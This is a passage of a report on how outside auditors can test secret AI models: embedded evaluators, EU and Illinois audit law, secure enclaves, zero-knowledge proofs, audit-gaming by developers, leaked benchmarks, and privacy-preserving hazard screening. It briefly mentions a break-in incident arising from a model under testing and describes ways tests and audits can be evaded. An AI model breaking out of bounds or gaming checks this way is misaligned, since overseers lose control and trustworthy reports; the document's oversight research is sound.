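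These problems became more important in September 2026, when, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to their own employees'. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, stands to gain because it was preparing to offer embedded evaluations. But METR's findings support its point, since the break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing an internal model.

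More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter that month, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depended on their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations and let them disagree publicly. This would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly auditor, but it would also give more people access to its secrets, and RAND's security experts tend to recommend giving access to fewer.

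The companies have so far been more willing to give evaluators access than to let them publish freely. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but argued that they had less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

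### What the law requires

A legal right to inspect would make auditors less dependent on a company's goodwill. The European Commission has had such a right since August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a company's documents don't show whether it is complying, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

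Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask for access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. This provision doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover them. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials and experts must keep trade secrets confidential. The Act doesn't specify how well they must secure a model, so a careful Commission would presumably examine it on the developer's systems.

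The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the Act and its own published safety framework, which must cover how it protects unreleased weights. The audit mainly examines the company's conduct, so the auditor may not need to test a model.

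The Act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, but whether that includes model weights is open to dispute. To protect its secrets, the developer may require auditors to work on its premises and sign confidentiality agreements, and may restrict them from taking notes or removing material. These rules are sensible protection against leaks, but strict limits on notes could make it hard for auditors to support an unwelcome finding later.

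The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The ban may also be narrower than the open letter's condition, since it is unclear whether an ordinary consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe in general terms what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The Act exempts unredacted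 reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but a developer could refuse to hand one over.

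## Auditing a model without handing it over

Confidentiality agreements and limits on note-taking depend on auditors keeping their word. Two technologies could instead limit what auditors can take away. A secure enclave runs the audit on hardware that neither the developer nor the auditor can look into. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the audit itself, then proves that it reported the result correctly. Enclaves already work with large models, but their protection has gaps. Proofs are still very slow for models of that size.

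### How an enclave audit works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that Google and several outside testers tried in 2026. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer or the auditor rents a server whose chips support secure enclaves, and starts an agreed set of programs on it.
2. The server computes a cryptographic hash of each layer of software as it loads. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, which produces the attestation.
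3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the test questions and the code that scores the answers. Everything travels encrypted, and only the enclave can decrypt it.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs the code only once both have approved it.
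6. The enclave releases the agreed results to one or both sides and shuts down, which destroys the key to its encrypted memory.

Whoever rents the server can turn the enclave off, but gets no other special power. A developer could use this to stop an audit that was going badly, although the auditor would notice.

A hash is useful only if the auditor knows which program it belongs to. The software should therefore be open source and compile to exactly the same file on anyone's computer. The auditor can then compile it and compare the hashes, or rely on someone else who has done so. The auditor also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in its signed statement, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.

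Reviewing the code is awkward because some of it may be secret. The code that runs a model shows how the model's parts fit together, and the scoring code may show what the auditor is looking for. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list can include functions that multiply numbers, but not functions that send data over a network. The auditor doesn't learn how the hidden code arranges the multiplications, but can be fairly confident that it won't send the test questions to the developer.

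### Google's pilot

Google DeepMind announced the pilot in August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights Google keeps secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

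AVERI could have sent its questions through Google's ordinary API without seeing the weights, so the enclave's main benefit was keeping the questions from Google (see the section on secret tests and hazard lists). Enclaves do more to protect weights when an auditor studies a model's activations, but the testers in this pilot only judged the model's replies.

The protection was also weaker than the announcements suggest. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software coordinating the tests, makes much the same claim in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. But Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps. Gemini's code relied on secret Google functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of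 the code or limit all of it to an approved list. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

These gaps matter more because the pilot ran on Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's guarantees fail if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, so users can rely on an enclave only if they think collusion is unlikely. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer, from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. Nothing suggests that Google looked at them, and AVERI knew about the problem with the code and accepted it. Still, AVERI was relying partly on Google's honesty, and the enclave was meant to make that reliance unnecessary. Using another company's cloud and having someone else verify the attestation would improve the setup considerably.

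Trask and colleagues don't report the model's size, its scores or the cost of the tests. They cite the chip maker NVIDIA as saying that running a model in an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing required. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing did.

An earlier trial gives some idea of the delay. In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried the method with public stand-ins for their secrets: GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, though moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds.

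### Looking at activations inside an enclave

Tlaie and Farrell argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that outside evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks, and discussed enclaves as one safeguard. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where Tlaie works, has since designed an enclave system for such audits. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe the design and a test of it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026). They work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in presenting the results favourably.

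Pour Demain's design lets the auditor record the model's activations and alter them to see how its behaviour changes. If the model consists of many specialised parts, called experts, the auditor can see which of them handle each piece of text. The auditor can also calculate gradients for the input, which help it search for harmful prompts. Separate controls restrict and monitor the data that leaves the enclave.

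These exit controls are harder to design for activations than for test scores. Suppose a model has 80 layers with 8,000 activations each and stores each activation in two bytes. It produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token. An auditor who exported the activations for a million tokens would have 1.3 terabytes of data, as much as the weights of a large model, and might be able to work out some of the weights from it.

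It would be much safer to analyse the activations inside the enclave. To find out whether a chatbot recognises its users' politics, for example, the auditor could upload conversations along with a probe that tries to predict each user's politics from the activations. Only the probe's success rate would need to leave the enclave. A developer could approve releasing that number much more readily than releasing a terabyte of raw activations, but the auditor couldn't look through the activations afterwards for something unexpected.

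Pour Demain tested the system on GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight NVIDIA H200 chips. With the tool for recording activations switched on, the model ran 33% slower in the enclave than outside it. In ordinary use, without the tool, the enclave slowed it by about 7%.

McCann-Sayles and Verma explain why the tool makes such a difference. A graphics chip gets its instructions from the main processor, and the enclave has to encrypt everything that passes between them. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions. Normally the software records the whole sequence once, then replays it with a single instruction for each token. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so it turns replay off, and the processor has to send hundreds of encrypted instructions per token.

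Losing the shortcut slows the model even without an enclave. In one set of timings, apparently from another model, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the recording tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave. The audit took nearly five times as long as normal use, mostly because of the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the shortcut only for the layers the auditor wants to see, but have not yet tried this.

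This overhead seems acceptable for an audit, since an auditor would need far less computation than a developer runs for its customers. The size of the largest models is a bigger obstacle. Eight H200 chips have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, current enclaves are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. An enclave for such a model would have to span several servers and encrypt the connections between them.

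Google's pilot used a secret model but did not examine its activations, while Pour Demain examined the activations of a model whose weights anyone can download. Auditing a secret model's activations would put more at risk than either project did.

### Trusting the chip and its surroundings

*KNOX* (2026), a proposal for testing AI models in secure hardware, cites research showing that attackers with physical access to a server can break the protection of an enclave. It therefore matters who controls the building. If the server is at the auditor's office, the auditor or a burglar might extract the weights. If it is in the developer's data centre, the developer might extract the test questions or tamper with the result. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests locking such servers in enclosures that prevent tampering, or at least record it.

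Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. If it lost control of the keys it uses to certify its chips, an attacker could present an ordinary computer as a secure enclave. The chip's lowest layers of software are secret, so nobody outside the company can check them fully. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that every customer gets the same low-level software, because this makes it hard to target one of them. But a flaw in that software would affect every customer.

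Government experts have mixed views of the technology. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that enclaves have vulnerabilities and lack security certifications, but considers them a significant extra layer of defence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that regulators can't rely on attestation from AI chips without further research and development.

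For valuable weights, it seems best to put the enclave in the developer's own data centre. Even if the enclave fails, the developer's existing guards and network limits still protect the weights, so the audit adds little exposure. The auditor bears most of the remaining risk, because the developer has physical access to a machine that holds the test questions. A developer that wanted to cheat might gladly accept this arrangement. An auditor who doubted the developer's honesty would want a neutral data centre, but moving the weights there would give thieves another target.

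### Proving a result with mathematics

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the example of an insurer that uses a secret model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to know how accurate the model is. The insurer first publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that works like a sealed envelope. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the insurer can't later find different weights that match it. The audit then works like this:

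1. The auditor sends the insurer a set of claims, along with the correct decisions.
2. The insurer runs its model on the claims and reports, for instance, that the model decided 93% of them correctly.
3. The insurer sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model really does get 93% of these claims right.
4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The insurer can't exaggerate the score or use a better model for the test than the one it committed to. But the insurer sees the auditor's data, which it wouldn't in an enclave audit. If an auditor used this method to test a lender for racial discrimination, the auditor would have to show the lender each applicant's race, unless the two added further protection.

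To make the proof, the developer turns the model's calculation into a long list of additions and multiplications. Most of a neural network already has this form, but some steps do not, such as a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer handles these steps with a table of allowed inputs and outputs, which would pair −3 with 0 and 5 with 5, for example. The developer then proves that every such step matches an entry in the table without revealing which one.

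The developer then commits to a scrambled record of every step and answers random tests on it, as a phone does in the EU's age checks. This makes the proof quick to check but slow to produce, because a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token and the developer has to include all of them.

Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built an early auditing system of this kind, ZKAudit, in 2024. It can prove facts about how a developer trained a model and on what data, such as whether the data included someone's copyrighted work. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, it worked on a recommendation model and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier. MobileNet v2 has about 3.5 million parameters, and GLM-5.1 has more than 200,000 times as many.

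Proofs for much larger models soon followed, but only for running a model, which is easier to prove than training one. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 test questions would take over ten days on one machine. That might be acceptable for an annual audit, especially with several machines, but a chatbot that had to prove every reply would be too slow.

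Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, judged in April that producing proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters required a prohibitive amount of computation. A month later, *AViD Workshop 2026* described real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. It reported that producing a proof had historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but that researchers had been narrowing the gap for two years.

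Enclaves add far less overhead than proofs for now, since even Pour Demain's system increased the running time by only about a third. Proofs make more sense for small models, or where the two sides cannot agree on whose hardware to trust. Scaramuzza and colleagues compared full proofs with lower-overhead methods and concluded that full proofs are best suited to audits on demand.

### Whether users get the audited model

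The proof in the insurer's audit applies only to the model in the sealed envelope, so after passing, the insurer could use a different model on real customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when the company was found to have programmed cars to pollute less during official tests than on the road.

The insurer could prevent this suspicion by sending each customer a proof that the committed model made the decision, but for a large model this would take far too much computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a less demanding scheme, which requires proofs for only a random sample of the model's replies. The developer has to commit to all its replies before the sample is drawn, so it can't prepare just the sampled ones. Suppose the auditor samples 1% of replies and a developer uses the wrong model for 1,000 of them. The chance that the sample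 misses all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. If the developer cheats only once, it has a 99% chance of escaping, so sampling is much better at catching widespread use of the wrong model than a single unfair decision.

Enclave audits have the same weakness. An attestation can show which weights the enclave loaded for the audit, but not which weights the developer uses to serve the public. A developer could solve this by also serving the public from enclaves, so that users could check that the model is the audited one. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running a model this way, to protect both its weights and users' conversations. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to specific weights.

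Even a perfect match between the audited model and the public one doesn't show that the model is good. Bicakci wants public agencies to use enclaves when AI helps assess grant applications, but stresses that while attestation can show which model and scoring rules an agency used, it can't show that the decision was right or fair.

### Passing by knowing the test

A developer can also pass an audit with a valid proof and a bad model. Luck and colleagues demonstrated this with proofs of accuracy. A developer who knew the test data in advance could design training data that produced a model with over 99% accuracy on the test but under 30% on new examples of the same kind. The proof would be valid because the committed model did score over 99% on the test. The researchers also found ways to cheat on tests of fairness and privacy.

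Checking the training process might not expose the trick, because the developer trains the model normally and only the data is manipulated. Luck and colleagues found that simple statistical comparisons between the training and test data did not detect it either.

They looked for this weakness in nine recent certification schemes from leading conferences and found at least six partly vulnerable. Some papers described their procedures in too little detail for a firm verdict but discussed using public test data, which would make their schemes vulnerable. The cryptography was sound, but the designers had effectively assumed that the developer would not prepare for the test. In practice, companies often show a developer the test data beforehand or use public benchmarks.

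Making the developer commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test data prevents it from tailoring the model to the test. But in an ordinary proof the developer sees the data during the audit, so the auditor needs fresh data next time. If the test uses data about people, each audit requires collecting more people's records. An insurer's customers or a lender's applicants would then have to disclose more so that the model could stay secret.

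An enclave could let the auditor reuse its questions by hiding them from the developer, at least until they leak or the published results reveal too much about them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in enclaves so that outsiders can verify how a model performed, but acknowledges that this verification would still depend on the hardware's makers.

### Hiding which answers the auditor will use

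Some auditors have neither an enclave nor a proof, and have to send their questions to the developer and trust the answers. A developer that recognises the auditor's questions can answer them differently from other users' questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements, which Japanese regulators searched for scams. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam adverts it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer scams in the library, although Meta had not dealt with scams more generally.

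A model's owner can fake a fairness test with only a few false answers. For example, suppose a lender's model approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, and the auditor will accept a gap of 5 percentage points. If the auditor asks about 200 applicants from each group, the lender can pass by reporting 20 refusals in group B as approvals. The reported gap falls from 15 points to 5, even though the other 380 answers are true.

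The auditor might catch this by including applicants whose real decisions it already knows, perhaps because they applied through the lender's website. One false answer about any of these applicants would expose the lender. If 20 of 400 answers were false, including ten such applicants would catch the lender about 40% of the time, provided the lender couldn't recognise them.

Godinot and colleagues propose to make cheating harder by hiding which answers the auditor will use. For the lender, it could work like this:

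1. The auditor and the lender agree on a list of, say, 4,000 applicants.
2. The lender runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a short code that fixes its answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor secretly chooses 400 of the applicants, including the ten whose real decisions it knows.
4. To retrieve one answer, the auditor sends 4,000 encrypted numbers. The number for the chosen applicant is 1 and all the others are 0, but the lender can't tell them apart.
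5. The lender multiplies each answer by its encrypted number and adds up the results, all without decrypting anything. Every answer except the chosen one becomes zero, so the auditor decrypts the total and gets the answer it wanted.

Cryptographers call this private information retrieval. The lender now has to falsify answers across the whole list. To shrink the gap to 5 points, it would need to falsify about 200 answers instead of 20. Even that may not be enough, because a random selection of 400 applicants can show a larger gap than the full list does. If the lender falsified 10% of its answers to allow for this, ten checks would have about a 65% chance of catching it.

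Godinot and colleagues prove that hiding the choice forces a dishonest company to falsify substantially more answers, and report that the method adds little work for the auditor. The company doesn't have to change its model, but must run it on many more cases. The auditor must also assemble a longer list of realistic loan applicants. If the applicants are real, the company receives thousands of extra records, most of which the auditor will never use. Invented applicants would avoid this, but the company might recognise them as invented.

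The method does not hide the audit itself, so a company could still use a fairer model for the whole list and go back to its usual one afterwards. The auditor's best protection is again to already have some of the real decisions, obtained without the company noticing.

### Choosing a method for each audit

Enclaves and proofs both suit a fixed test, in which the two sides agree in advance on the questions, the scoring and what the auditor will learn. A proof is reasonable for a lender's credit model, which may be small enough for a proof to be generated quickly. Of the two, only an enclave is practical for a large language model. An enclave can also run an agreed test on the model's activations if the auditor knows beforehand what to look for.

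Auditors often don't know in advance what they will need to ask. METR's investigators at OpenAI found gaps in the first set of transcripts and asked for more, and each discovery could raise new questions. In an enclave, every new question may need new code that both sides have to approve. If each approval took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 trial, approvals for 50 small experiments would take about 23 hours. With proofs, the developer would have to express each experiment as a new mathematical statement and then spend hours or days proving the answer.

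Approving a set of tools instead of individual experiments would give auditors more freedom. Pour Demain's four operations partly do this, because an auditor could combine them in many ways, but they don't include fine-tuning, which auditors use to find out what a model could do without its safeguards. A broader set of tools would also give a dishonest auditor more ways to smuggle out weights, so the developer would have to watch the results more closely.

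For open-ended audits, developers will probably have to keep letting investigators into their offices. An enclave could still help with the routine part by running the same tests on each new version of a model. The investigators could then spend their limited time on site following up strange results.

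## Secret tests and hazard lists that lose value when shared

The outside testers in Google's enclave pilot also had a reason to keep their questions secret. Once a developer has seen the questions, it can train its next model on the answers, and the questions no longer measure much. Governments and biologists face a more dangerous version of this problem, because knowledge that would help AI companies and DNA manufacturers recognise dangerous requests could also help someone make a weapon.

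### How a leaked test inflates scores

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies used for years to compare their models. Each task gives a model a real bug report from a public software project, and hidden tests check whether the model has fixed the bug. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark. AI companies train their models on the projects' public code, which includes the fixes that human programmers wrote, so the answers can leak without anyone trying to cheat.

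OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact task wording for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to produce details of the task and its fix, including line numbers.

OpenAI had also identified tasks that were almost impossible to solve honestly, for example because the hidden tests required a setting with a specific name that wasn't in the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, its written reasoning included the missing name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If leaked knowledge explains all 31, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score. The best score on the test had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. The true effect could be smaller, since GPT-5.2 may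 have guessed some of the names, or larger, since leaked answers would also help with tasks that could be solved honestly.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath was meant to avoid such leaks by keeping its problems unpublished. Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned mathematicians to write several hundred problems, many of which would take an expert hours or days. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

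In January 2025, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and most of their solutions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that it was an AI company. The news drew angry criticism, which Meyer (2025) covered for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

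In the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. One reader replied that Epoch should get the agreement in writing. Even a company that kept such a promise could benefit from seeing the problems, because it could use them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's competitors could not do the same, since Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

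Epoch's main safeguard is to withhold some of the material from OpenAI. OpenAI can see all the problems in the three easier tiers, but not all the solutions. In Tier 4, the hardest, Epoch withholds 20 of the 48 test problems and their solutions. If OpenAI had trained on the answers, its models should do better on the other 28 problems than on the 20 withheld ones. Epoch reported results for three OpenAI models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

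| Model | Solved of the 28 problems OpenAI can see | Solved of the 20 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two attempts) | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 | 11 |

All three models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, so Epoch found no sign that the company had trained on the answers. The held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a small advantage. Comparing OpenAI's models with its competitors' on both sets would help rule this out, because the competitors have seen neither. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

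Each test also makes the problems less secret. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the problems on the ChatGPT website, so the text of the held-out problems passed through OpenAI's servers. The solutions did not, but a company with strong mathematicians and models could work some of them out.

### Privacy for the evaluator as well as the developer

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluations won't be reliable unless both sides can keep secrets. They describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to hide. An evaluator may want to see a model's internals, its training data, or a version without safeguards. The developer doesn't strictly need to see the evaluator's questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. Goyal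 and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary query access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. A developer can guard against this most easily by watching the evaluator's queries, but doing so reveals the test.

Evaluators may also need to hide their scoring method. If a developer knows that an evaluator will judge its safety filter only by the share of dangerous requests it blocks, the developer can get a perfect score by blocking every request.

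Evaluators usually query a secret model through the developer's servers. Some developers offer not to record a customer's queries, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator may be unable to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore gave o3 only a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could watch the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. They also discuss cryptography and secure enclaves. An intermediary requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, which it can refuse to do as long as evaluations are voluntary.

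Hiding a test's method from the developer can make the test less effective. After the organisation now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more access and information instead. The evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent.

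### Who checks a secret test?

A more serious objection is that outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath's problems, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. That June it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

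According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. The faulty test had therefore ranked the models fairly accurately but understated how good they all were at mathematics. In a test of dangerous abilities, that kind of error could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

Public tests have serious errors too. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found major flaws in 59.4% of them. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the whole test, which experts had reviewed before it was published in 2024. OpenAI recommended another public test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken. Publishing a test lets outsiders look for mistakes, but they may take years to find them.

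Bucknall and colleagues find the case for openness compelling, but think evaluators could earn public trust without publishing the questions. An official body could accredit evaluators, or evaluators could reveal more about tests on less sensitive subjects. Accreditation might not have helped with FrontierMath, because Epoch, a respected organisation that used expert mathematicians, could well have passed. Checking a few of the questions would have worked better. If an outside body had drawn 12 problems at random from the original FrontierMath, about five would have contained errors. The mathematicians checking them could have signed confidentiality agreements, leaving the rest of the test secret.

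Some tests don't need a secret answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses problems that nobody has solved and programs that can check a proposed solution. No answer can leak until someone finds one, and after that the problem is of little use as a test. Epoch charges for access to the checking programs, but has committed to offer it uniformly and to give nobody exclusive access, which avoids the complaint about OpenAI. The method works only for problems whose solutions a program can check, such as constructing an object with certain properties.

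### Building a nuclear filter without sharing nuclear secrets

A student asking a chatbot how a reactor works may use many of the same words as a spy looking for weapons secrets. Anthropic wanted a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, to tell them apart. The people best able to judge which questions are worrying work for the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. But much of what they know is classified, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations.

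Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the two had been working together for over a year before they announced the classifier in August 2025. Anthropic describes how they built it:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous information out of it.
2. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to show Anthropic.
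3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

The NNSA thus gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without the secrets behind them, and received invented conversations rather than real ones. A thief who obtained the list could still try to word requests to avoid the warning signs. Anthropic plans to share its approach with other AI companies, so more of them may eventually hold such a list.

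In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged no benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Because every error was a missed harmful prompt, these rates imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so only about 80 were benign.

Eighty benign conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of benign conversations would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 30,000 false alarms.

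Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on some real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises many flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well overall, but gives no error rates for real conversations.

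Those rates would be hard to measure under this arrangement. The NNSA experts who could best judge a borderline conversation don't see real ones, and the Anthropic staff who do see them may not know whether a technical detail is dangerous. Anthropic could reduce this problem by writing artificial versions of the cases that confused the classifier and sending those to the NNSA.

### Screening DNA orders without reading them

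Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised manufacturers, some of which check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. The orders are often trade secrets, so customers don't want the keeper of the list to read them. The keeper can't safely give the list to every manufacturer either, because a complete, up-to-date list would show potential attackers what experts fear most.

SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, compares orders with the list while hiding each from the other. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe the method, which is related to private set intersection:

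1. The manufacturer's computer cuts an order into short overlapping fragments and turns each into a number.
2. It scrambles each number with a random number of its own and sends the result to a group of key servers.
3. The key servers scramble it again with a secret key and send it back.
4. The manufacturer's computer removes its own scrambling, which leaves a code that depends only on the fragment and the secret key.
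5. It sends the code to a database of codes that were made from the hazard list with the same key.
6. The database returns any matches, with a signed and dated receipt that the manufacturer can keep as proof of screening.

Multiplication gives a rough idea of how this works. Suppose a fragment becomes the number 12 and the manufacturer picks 5 at random. It multiplies them and sends the result, 60, to the key servers, which multiply it by their secret key, 7, and return 420. The manufacturer divides by 5 and gets 84, which is 12 times 7. If the database contains 84, the fragment is on the list. In this toy version, the manufacturer could find the key by dividing 84 by 12, but the real system uses an operation that nobody can practically reverse in this way.

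An ordinary hash would hide these short fragments no better than it hides a common password, because anyone with the hashes could test guesses against them. With SecureDNA, testing a guess requires the key servers, which limit how many fragments each manufacturer can submit.

SecureDNA splits the key into shares so that the calculation takes, for example, any three of five servers. The servers regularly replace their shares, so a thief would have to break into three of them between replacements. An escrow scheme could split a key the same way to protect AI users' names.

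The database's operator learns the length of each order and which listed hazard, if any, it matches. The operator may also learn whether different customers have ordered the same fragment. The manufacturer already knows the order and learns the result of the check. If the order matches a publicly known hazard, the manufacturer also learns which one.

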